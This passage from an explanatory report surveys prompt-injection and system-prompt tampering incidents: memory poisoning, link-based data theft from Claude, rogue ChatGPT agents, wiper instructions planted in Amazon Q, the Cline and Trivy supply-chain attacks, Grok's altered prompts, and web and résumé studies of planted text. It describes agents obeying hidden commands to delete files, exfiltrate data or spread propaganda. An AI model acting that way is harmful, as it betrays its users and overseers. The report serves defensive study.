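Other researchers have planted memories in hosted products. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an image that led Claude to save invented facts about its user. The researcher used a separate paid account, so the test involved no one else's data, and found newer models much harder to attack. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) covers MemoryTrap, a method from the network company Cisco that reached the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and other text that the agent trusts as instructions. A fix was in place by the time the article appeared in April.

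Attackers can also steal what an assistant remembers about its user. In July, Willison (2026) described Ayush Paul's test of the ordinary Claude chat service, which met all three conditions for data theft. It stored notes about the user, it could read a stranger's web page, and it sent a request to a page's owner whenever it opened the page. To prevent such theft, Anthropic had restricted Claude to opening addresses that the user had typed or that its own search tool had returned, so it could not create an address containing private data.

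The rule had an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. Paul built a site that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer by following such links in an order that spelled them out. The site showed the malicious page only to Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic removed the exception but paid Paul no reward, saying its own staff had already found the problem.

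Paul's test is useful evidence about defences as well as attacks. Anthropic's rule was ordinary code, so no wording could stop it from blocking an address that Claude had invented. It failed at the one gap its developers had left. The model, by contrast, accepted a fairly implausible reason for giving its user's name.

### An agent of the attacker's own

Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, found a way to create a new agent inside a victim's account, whereas the attackers in the cases so far interfere with an existing assistant. OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents that run on a schedule and use connected services such as email. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger* describes a link to ChatGPT that carried the attacker's instructions. If an employee clicked it, ChatGPT built and published an agent that followed those instructions.

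The attacker in effect wrote the new agent's system prompt. The agent had the employee's identity and connections, and it ran without the usual approval steps. It checked the employee's inbox for new instructions every five minutes, so the attacker could keep directing it by email. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* compares this with cross-site request forgery, an older attack on websites in which a bad link triggers a single action the user never intended, though here that action created an agent that kept acting.

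Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* reports that every organisation using these agents with authorised connectors was exposed until OpenAI fixed the flaw. These organisations could have been attacked, but each attack still needed an employee to click the link, and the harm depended on which services that person had connected. OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no sign of abuse.

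Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon, had a related weakness, which Adversa AI includes in its July list. Researchers at the security company Intezer showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite the file that lists its tool servers and then start a server belonging to the attacker. After Kiro read a single page, the attacker could run code on the developer's computer and add lasting text to Kiro's tool descriptions. Amazon has fixed this too.

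### How far a demonstration can be trusted

A working attack on a live product proves that the product was vulnerable on the day of the test. A laboratory result cannot prove this, because laboratory tests leave out whatever the vendor has added to the product. For instance, Rahman and Kim's reframed requests often worked on GPT-4o in their own test but never on the ChatGPT website.

How often an attack path works depends on where the flaw is. Lilli's database, the forged click and the ChatGPT link all involved flaws in ordinary code, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input. One successful attack is therefore nearly as good evidence as a hundred that the path works reliably. Outsiders can sometimes confirm such a flaw without attacking anyone, as The Hacker News did by reading the extension's code.

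EchoLeak and Paul's test also depended on a model following the attacker's instructions, which models do inconsistently. A single success says little about how often an attack works, since one that works only 5% of the time can also succeed on the first try. Researchers also tend to publish the wording that finally worked and seldom say how many versions failed before it. IronCore Labs' account of its failures is therefore unusually helpful, and the 56 cases that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing are better evidence than a video of one success.

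Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and could trick four of them into handing over personal data. This is better evidence than a single example picked because it worked, but it measures only how many browsers could be tricked, not how likely an attack on one of those four is to succeed.

Severity scores rate how bad a flaw would be if somebody exploited it. Manifold gave the forged click 7.7 with the approval step and 9.6 without it. Those scores don't measure the danger to Claude's users as a group, which depends heavily on how many had turned the approval step off and how many had installed a malicious extension.

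Demonstrations provide the weakest evidence on whether criminals had already used the same attacks. The reassurances about EchoLeak, Lilli and the ChatGPT link all rest on a lack of evidence of abuse. Their value depends on how well the vendor could have detected abuse. If there was a 10% chance that somebody had exploited a flaw, and an investigation would uncover half of such cases, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 5%. McKinsey at least brought in an outside forensics firm. Users are unlikely to be much help in detecting abuse, since the victim of an attack like EchoLeak would have seen, at most, a broken image in an otherwise normal answer.

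## Incidents in which hidden instructions were changed

The researchers who got into Lilli and Copilot stopped before causing harm. In a few other cases, someone changed the hidden instructions of a live system or planted text that led to a real loss. The best documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. As far as anyone can tell, the changes to Grok's instructions came from inside the company, not from an outsider who broke in.

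### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI let users read the prompt, and several pointed out the line on X. Users also got Grok to reveal the instruction by asking how it had decided who spreads the most misinformation (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

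Babuschkin said xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, but he gave no times. He also said that "the system is working as it should". That is only partly right, because users could see the edit in the open prompt, but nothing inside xAI had stopped one person from making it.

Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering Grok in other ways, such as through further training. A routine model update could also explain the change, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

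Somebody changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Users who asked about a baseball player's pay or a photo of a dog got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about attacks on white farmers. Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, was the first to document the pattern. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC journalists got the same replies from several accounts, which made it unlikely that individual users had provoked them.

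The replies continued for a few hours that Wednesday, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). By Thursday they had stopped, and somebody had deleted the existing ones. xAI issued a statement late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. The company blamed "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

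xAI did not name anyone, publish the altered text or explain how the change got past review. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee made it, and xAI's promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review points the same way. Grok itself posted that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but this is worthless as evidence, because a model cannot see who edited its prompt. The claim that the change was unauthorised therefore rests on xAI's word alone.

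The edit may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa might have extended to the Holocaust. xAI attributed the answer to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

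### An authorised change that went wrong

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI itself edited Grok's prompt, which it was by then publishing. It added a directive to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the directive the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

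xAI later gave a different cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff noticed bad replies in the morning, then experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible. They blamed three: one told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, another to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI took the chatbot offline, removed the old code and apologised.

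Two of those lines look harmless, and a reviewer checking them for political bias would probably have approved them. Because the system prompt instructed Grok to match the posts around it, an extremist thread could shape its answers even if the thread contained no commands.

The timing slightly supports xAI's account, since the published edit had been in place for at least a day before the update. xAI's tests are stronger evidence, though outsiders have only the company's description of them. The published line about political incorrectness closely resembles the old one about giving offence, so both may have contributed.

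Requiring approval for every edit could have prevented the February change, and the May change too if nobody could bypass the requirement. It would not have helped in July, when xAI's own update produced a prompt that apparently nobody had intended. Reading the published prompt might not have revealed the problem either, because other code added the old instructions. Someone would have had to test the full set of instructions Grok was receiving.

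### Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. On 13 July 2025, an outsider added a destructive instruction to the extension's public code, and Amazon released the altered extension to customers four days later.

Anyone can propose a change to public code, and Amazon's automated build service, CodeBuild, ran such proposals before anyone had approved them. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explains in a bulletin on CodeBuild that a proposal could read an access token, a kind of password for software, from the build machine's memory. The outsider obtained a token this way. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS acknowledges that the token's permissions were too broad, which let the outsider write directly to the code. The release process then included the addition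 automatically.

The addition was a few lines of code that started Amazon Q on the user's computer, turned off its confirmation requests and instructed it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. It did not change the assistant's system prompt. According to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* (2025), a script fetched the instruction only when Amazon built the public release, so tests on other builds would not have included it.

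Version 1.84.0, which contained the instruction, was the current release for about 31 hours. Toulas (2025) reports in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* that the extension had nearly one million installs. This number covers every version, so it is little help in estimating how many people received the altered one.

AWS attributes the lack of damage to a syntax error, but its wording changed. On 23 July, it wrote that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, it wrote that the malicious code had gone out with the extension but had failed to execute. Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that the code did run on users' machines and then failed because of a typo. These accounts are compatible if the added code started but failed before the assistant could act on the instruction.

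Even so, AWS could not have checked every computer. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist, points out in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* that the instruction told the assistant to log its deletions in a file on the same machine it was wiping. AWS's confidence must therefore come from reading the code, which is fairly good evidence when the fault is a plain syntax error. The attacker told 404 Media that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security (SC Media repeats the claim). Nobody can verify the motive, but the attacker had enough access to do far more damage.

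AWS found the intrusion while investigating a report about CodeBuild from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It revoked the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 on 19 July and withdrew version 1.84.0. It published a bulletin on 23 July, about 11 hours after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story. Customers who still had version 1.84.0 had no public warning to remove it during those four days.

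Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI "was the bait" and badly managed credentials were the problem. He is right about how the attacker got in, and somebody with the same access could have shipped ordinary malware. But the assistant already had the tools and permissions to find and delete files, so the attacker tried to use a paragraph of English instead of writing a program to do it.

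### Cline and Trivy

The clearest case from 2026 with a confirmed victim involves the coding tool Cline. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to handle new issue reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, its title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) showed on a copy of the project that instructions in a title could make Claude run an outsider's code. An attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and steal the tokens used to publish Cline's software.

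Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a substantive answer, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the weakness within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of the program, which also installed the assistant OpenClaw on users' computers.

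Cline replaced that version after about eight hours. By then, people had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity count reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Cline reported that nobody took any user data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. The harm was therefore slight, but only because the attacker chose a mild payload.

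It is not certain that the attacker got in through prompt injection. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the release process between 31 January and 3 February, and called the problem-report assistant the most obvious way in, but could not prove it. Cline confirmed the weakness and the stolen token but did not identify a malicious report. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised releases. Six days later, the attacker used a token that Cline had overlooked.

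The **Trivy** attack came closer to data theft. On 27 and 28 February 2026, attackers published two altered versions of an extension for Trivy, a program that looks for security flaws. They had first stolen a token belonging to Trivy's maker, Aqua, according to VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The altered extension started any AI coding assistants it found on the developer's computer, including Claude and Codex. It then prompted them to gather sensitive information and publish it through GitHub, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026).

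The security company Socket noticed the altered versions of the Trivy extension, and the marketplace withdrew them on 28 February. Van der Zee and Burckhardt's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* (2026) reports that the added code was only in the published extension, so a developer who inspected Trivy's public code would have found nothing wrong. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026) advises users to replace their passwords and keys but does not name anyone who lost data.

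### A loss caused by a public post

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth about $150,000 to $200,000 without changing any hidden instructions. Bankr, a trading service, automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. The attacker posted a message in Morse code that led Grok to produce a transfer command. Bankr's bot treated Grok's output as a valid order and sent 3 billion tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*.

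The flaw was mostly in the connection between the two systems. Grok replied to a stranger's post, as it routinely does, and Bankr treated the reply as permission to spend money. The attacker had also found a membership token in Grok's wallet, which seems to have widened the wallet's transfer rights, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the theft as realised harm to property. Most of the money was reportedly returned. The evidence is weaker than for Amazon Q or Cline, where the companies published their own accounts. The entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), for example, relies on press and blog reports.

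### Why a quiet change might never enter the record

Leaving aside the theft from Grok's wallet, in which nobody altered an instruction or a component, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who made the change | How long it was live | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee, without approval | Briefly; xAI gave no times | Users who saw the instruction |
| Grok, May 2025 | Apparently an employee | A few hours | Users and reporters on X |
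| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, by mistake | 16 hours | xAI, while Grok was posting in public |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An outsider with a stolen token | About 31 hours as the current release | Amazon, after an outside report about CodeBuild |
| Cline, February 2026 | An outsider with a stolen token | About eight hours | Cline's account does not say |
| Trivy, February 2026 | Outsiders with a stolen token | About a day | Socket |

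The outsiders all got in by stealing a publishing credential, and at Amazon and Trivy they didn't need an AI model to steal it. Insiders at xAI already had the access they needed. None of these changes lasted long after someone noticed it, so the main danger is in the period before anyone notices.

The May change to Grok's instructions was easy to notice because Grok replied publicly and brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday that whoever made the change had apparently made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. Without that mistake, Grok might have given the scripted answer only to people who asked about South Africa, and many would have taken it for the model's own view. The February edit affected only one kind of question, and users found it because they could see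 the instruction.

Most companies' assistants offer neither advantage. If an intruder told the freight company's assistant to favour one hotel chain, each answer would go to a single employee, who could not read the prompt and would have no reason to compare answers with colleagues.

For a change to enter the public record, somebody has to notice odd behaviour, trace it to the hidden text and publish the finding:

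Pr(recorded) = Pr(noticed) × Pr(traced, if noticed) × Pr(published, if traced).

As an invented example, suppose these chances are 90%, 90% and 80% for a loud change, and 10%, 30% and 50% for a quiet one. Multiplied together, they mean that about 65% of loud changes would enter the record, compared with 1.5% of quiet ones. If both kinds were equally common, the record would contain about 43 loud changes for every quiet one.

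The last factor depends partly on the operator, and operators have been slow to volunteer information. xAI explained the May change after a day of news coverage, AWS published its bulletin after 404 Media's story, and Cline acted on Khan's report only after Khan made it public. A company that found an inconspicuous change in an internal assistant might fix it without telling anyone.

In no confirmed case has an outsider rewritten an operator's system prompt to steal data. The attackers who altered the Trivy extension wanted data, but they gave their instruction to assistants on developers' own computers, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. The people who changed Grok's prompt were apparently insiders, and the change altered its answers.

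Poor detection may explain this gap, but a simpler possible reason is that an intruder who can rewrite a system prompt can often reach the data directly. By CodeWall's account, Lilli's prompts were in the same database as the chat messages, so a thief could have copied the messages without changing the prompts. Rewriting a prompt makes more sense for an attacker who wants to collect what users will type in future or to influence their decisions, which are also the uses a company would find hardest to detect.

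## Measurements of planted instructions in the wild

Incident records include only attacks that somebody noticed, traced and published. Planted instructions are easier to count because they often stay in place, and researchers can search for them whether or not they ever affected a model. Several groups have searched for them since 2025. Their studies show how many attempts they found and what the attempts seemed meant to do, but rarely whether an attempt worked.

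### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They used a program to search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. They then checked the matches, judging near-identical ones in groups, and found that 12,075 (43%) were instructions meant for an AI system. Many of the rest came from tutorials, news articles and other pages that discuss the attack.

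The confirmed instances were on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million, and on 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The additional instances add variety but can't be used to estimate how common planted text is, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched one of their phrases from these search engines.

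Probably far fewer than 15,387 people wrote these texts. The researchers grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of them covered 95% of all instances. One template, which tells an AI system to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. That looks more like the work of one operator or one piece of shared software than a thousand separate decisions. Another template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

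In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 81% of the instances, and 18% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job adverts. Only 220 instances, about 2%, came from comments and other posts by users. Strangers therefore rarely planted commands on other people's pages, although this scenario is common in laboratory work.

The researchers sorted the instances by apparent aim. One instance could have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

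| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's work, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

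Khodayari and colleagues call the first aim offensive and the next two defensive, but the distinction depends partly on viewpoint. AI crawlers were the main apparent target, and a publisher that tells them to output random numbers may simply want them to stop copying its articles. Much of this text seems to come from a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their content. Only 13 instances, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to obtain secrets. Another 157, on 24 hosts, contained destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database.

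About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. More than half were in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends along with a page. An assistant that receives only the page's text would not receive those. Authors had usually hidden the rest too. When the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, they still found 2,939 of the instances written into the page itself, and 92% of these were invisible to a human visitor because of their colour, size or position.

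Much of the planted text had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained planted text. But this method starts from text still online in October 2025, so it cannot detect attacks that were posted and removed before then.

### Whether models follow what is out there

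Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different planted texts at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages the texts came from. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read all the answers. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Followed the planted text | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
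| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open-weight models reading plain text had the highest rate, following 8% of the planted texts. The other groups of models, including commercial ones, followed between 2.4% and 3.4% when reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was hidden, so the planted sentence looks like part of the article.

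The rates for page code and full responses are low partly because these inputs were too long for some models, which caused trials to fail. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so failures do not explain the whole gap with plain text. The snapshot is the fairest comparison with plain text because it caused few failures, and its rate was still much lower.

The commercial models flagged the planted text in 25% of trials and the small models in 5%. In six cases, a model identified the text as an injection but followed its instructions anyway.

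These rates are not directly comparable to those of the Gray Swan contest, though they may look similar. The contest counted harmful actions by agents under attacks that people had written for the task. In this experiment, the models only wrote summaries, and many of the planted texts asked for something harmless. The experiment shows that crude text written for whatever AI system reads it occasionally works, but not how often an agent with access to email would carry out a harmful command.

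### Rises and shares without a base

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for planted instructions and published its results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the suspicious text by purpose, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to get a business recommended, and text meant to keep AI systems away. Text on one site was meant to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

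Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

The most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so readers cannot tell whether the rise could be due to chance. An increase of 32% could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If cases arise independently, the difference between two counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum. For the smaller counts that is √58 ≈ 8, as large as the rise itself, so chance could easily explain it. For the larger counts it is √5,800 ≈ 76, so a rise of 800 is very unlikely to be chance.

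Cases on the web are not independent, since one operator can put the same text on hundreds of pages. In the Khodayari collection, the 170 instances that were designed to obtain secrets or contained destructive commands were on at most 34 hosts. If Google's malicious category is similar, a few sites could have produced the whole increase. The archive's editions also differ in size, and Google did not say whether it had adjusted for that. The rise is still some evidence of growing interest, though weak, and two dates are too few to project a trend.

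Some press coverage made the problem sound more widespread than the counts showed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, but the measured rate was 8 pages per million.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. It reports that 14.2% of the planted instructions it detected aimed to destroy data and 9.5% aimed to get past an AI content reviewer. It gives no total, so these percentages could represent a handful of cases or thousands. It also classes 37.8% of the text as visible, far more than Khodayari and colleagues found, probably because the two teams studied different pages and used different definitions.

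Unit 42's individual cases are more informative. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad reviewer in actual use. Other pages contained instructions for AI agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through an online payment service. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

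Planted text is not a sign of malice in itself. Unit 42's own article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

### Companies that want an assistant to remember them

In February 2026, Microsoft described a method companies use to promote themselves through AI assistants. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button links to an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and the link contains a prewritten request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. When somebody clicks the button, the assistant opens with that request already entered.

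Text sent this way has more authority than a planted web page, because the assistant receives it as the user's own message. Suppose Dana, planning the trip to Rotterdam, clicks such a button on a hotel chain's travel blog. The freight company's assistant might then favour the chain on every later trip, following an instruction that Dana gave without reading.

Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days. It found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The makers of one tool advertised it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is the work of getting websites ranked higher in search results). Such tools would explain why companies in unrelated industries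 used nearly the same wording.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note or whether any recommendation changed. It said results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. In laboratory tests, most assistants saved false preferences from documents, which makes it plausible that some attempts succeeded, but those tests used a different route. Microsoft's warnings about ruined businesses and misled parents describe invented scenarios.

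The count is also probably too low, because it covers only links sent by email and leaves out buttons that people found by browsing. Microsoft did not publish how many links it reviewed, so readers can't calculate what share of them carried such a request.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants have a reason to plant instructions in their résumés, since many employers now use language models to screen them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that makes recruitment software. Their program looked for text that software could read but a person could not see, such as white letters on a white page, and then used GPT-5 to judge whether the text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

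The true share could be higher or lower than this estimate, which Zhang and colleagues call a lower bound. They estimated from a manual check that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, often caused by decorative text or leftovers from file conversion. They also read 100 of the résumés that two detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden. That result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3% among the cleared résumés, which would put the overall share near 4%.

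More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Applicants had hidden lists of skills, or copied the requirements from the job advert, to improve their chances with keyword-matching software. This is closer to planting a falsehood than to instructing a model. Some applicants had done it in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. About 140 résumés, or 0.07%, contained an explicit instruction, such as to recommend the candidate.

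Even that smaller figure is about 700 per million, nearly 90 times the rate of pages with planted text in the Common Crawl sample. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a much higher rate is not surprising, because an applicant can expect a machine to read the document and gains directly from misleading it.

In the set of résumés that covers the longest period, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more careful as employers learned of the trick. The data did not include hiring decisions, so nobody knows whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

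### Tools for sale on criminal forums

By the summer of 2026, criminals had begun to sell ready-made tools for planting instructions. *Notes from Underground*, a July report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Prices started at about $150 a month.

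Calendar invitations may be the most troublesome of these because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts. An assistant summarising the week's meetings could then read the planted text without anyone opening the message. In Proofpoint's example, the attacker used the text to tell the assistant to upload financial data to the attacker's site and then delete the instruction.

Some of the products may not work. One PDF contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, but Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the part of the file where the seller had put it. Ordinary virus scanners didn't flag the file because it contained no malware.

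Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale. It suggested criminals had little reason to change methods while defrauding people still worked so well. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but they don't establish that the products have stolen anything, and outsiders cannot check what Proofpoint saw on closed forums. Still, the sellers chose email, attachments and calendars, which a search of public web pages does not cover.

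### What the searches miss

Searching for known phrases can miss planted instructions that are worded differently or disguised. Khodayari and colleagues searched page text, mostly for English wording, so they could miss other languages, new phrasings and instructions inside images. Unit 42 found pages that used lookalike letters, encoded text or scripts that assemble the instruction only after the page has loaded. A plain falsehood, such as a wrong hotel limit, contains no telltale phrase. The résumé study gives an idea of how much detectors can miss. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 100 résumés known to contain hidden text, and two of them caught 5 and 7. The third caught 87 but also flagged nearly every honest résumé.

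Public archives also leave out much of what assistants read. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google left social media for a separate study. Yet the theft from Grok's wallet began with a post on X, and *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes laboratory attacks that use social media posts to bias an assistant's memory. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents, as Ayush Paul's site did in the test of Claude, and give an archive's crawler a harmless page.

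*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 research papers on a public preprint site, mostly by searching for phrases that ask for praise. Authors can include such text in the version reviewers read and remove it before publication, so 18 is probably an undercount. *PhantomLint* (2025) found similar text in CVs, theses and personal homepages.

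Targeted theft is the hardest attack for these searches to find. An attacker who wants to influence every passing crawler has to publish the text where crawlers go, but stealing the freight company's payroll file may take only one email to customer service, which will never be in a web archive. The 13 attempts to obtain secrets that Khodayari and colleagues found therefore can't be used to estimate how many such emails people send.

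Companies that run email services and AI assistants can more easily count instructions hidden in messages, because the messages pass through their own systems. Microsoft's review of links shows that such companies can search at that scale, but it covered requests written into links, not instructions hidden in messages.

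## Tests of defences

The freight company can't predict from counts of planted text how many malicious emails it will receive, so it has to choose defences by what they stop and what they cost. Researchers have studied attacks more than defences. Mu and colleagues found that data poisoning attacks alone made up 28.4% of the literature on the security of retrieval systems, while general defence frameworks made up 14.9%. A defence also tends to cover only one route. Locking the system prompt can stop an administrator from rewriting it, but malicious emails have to be screened separately.

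### Protecting the operator's instructions

A company can guard its system prompt the way software teams guard important code. Access control limits who can edit it. A version history records each edit with its author and time, so the company can see what changed and restore the earlier text. Review requires a second person to approve an edit before it takes effect.

In the incidents at xAI and Amazon, such controls failed because nobody had to approve an edit, somebody got round the review, or a stolen token gave too much access. These cases are a biased sample because blocked edits rarely make the news. They don't show how often the controls work, and evidence on this is limited.

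Publishing the prompt lets outsiders review it, as they did with Grok's in February 2025. But it also shows attackers the exact wording, and outsiders can check only what the company publishes. In July 2025, the published text left out some of what Grok received.

A company can also have its software check the prompt each time it loads. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. When the freight company approves a prompt *s*, it stores the fingerprint *H*(*s*). Later the application loads some text *s′*, computes its fingerprint, and starts the assistant only if

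*H*(*s′*) = *H*(*s*).

Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint. The chance that a particular altered text has the same fingerprint as the original is about 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

The stored fingerprint needs protection too. An intruder who can rewrite prompts in a database, as CodeWall said was possible with Lilli, could also replace a fingerprint stored beside them. To solve this problem, the company signs the fingerprint with a private key that it keeps elsewhere. The application checks the signature with a public key, which cannot be used to create new signatures.

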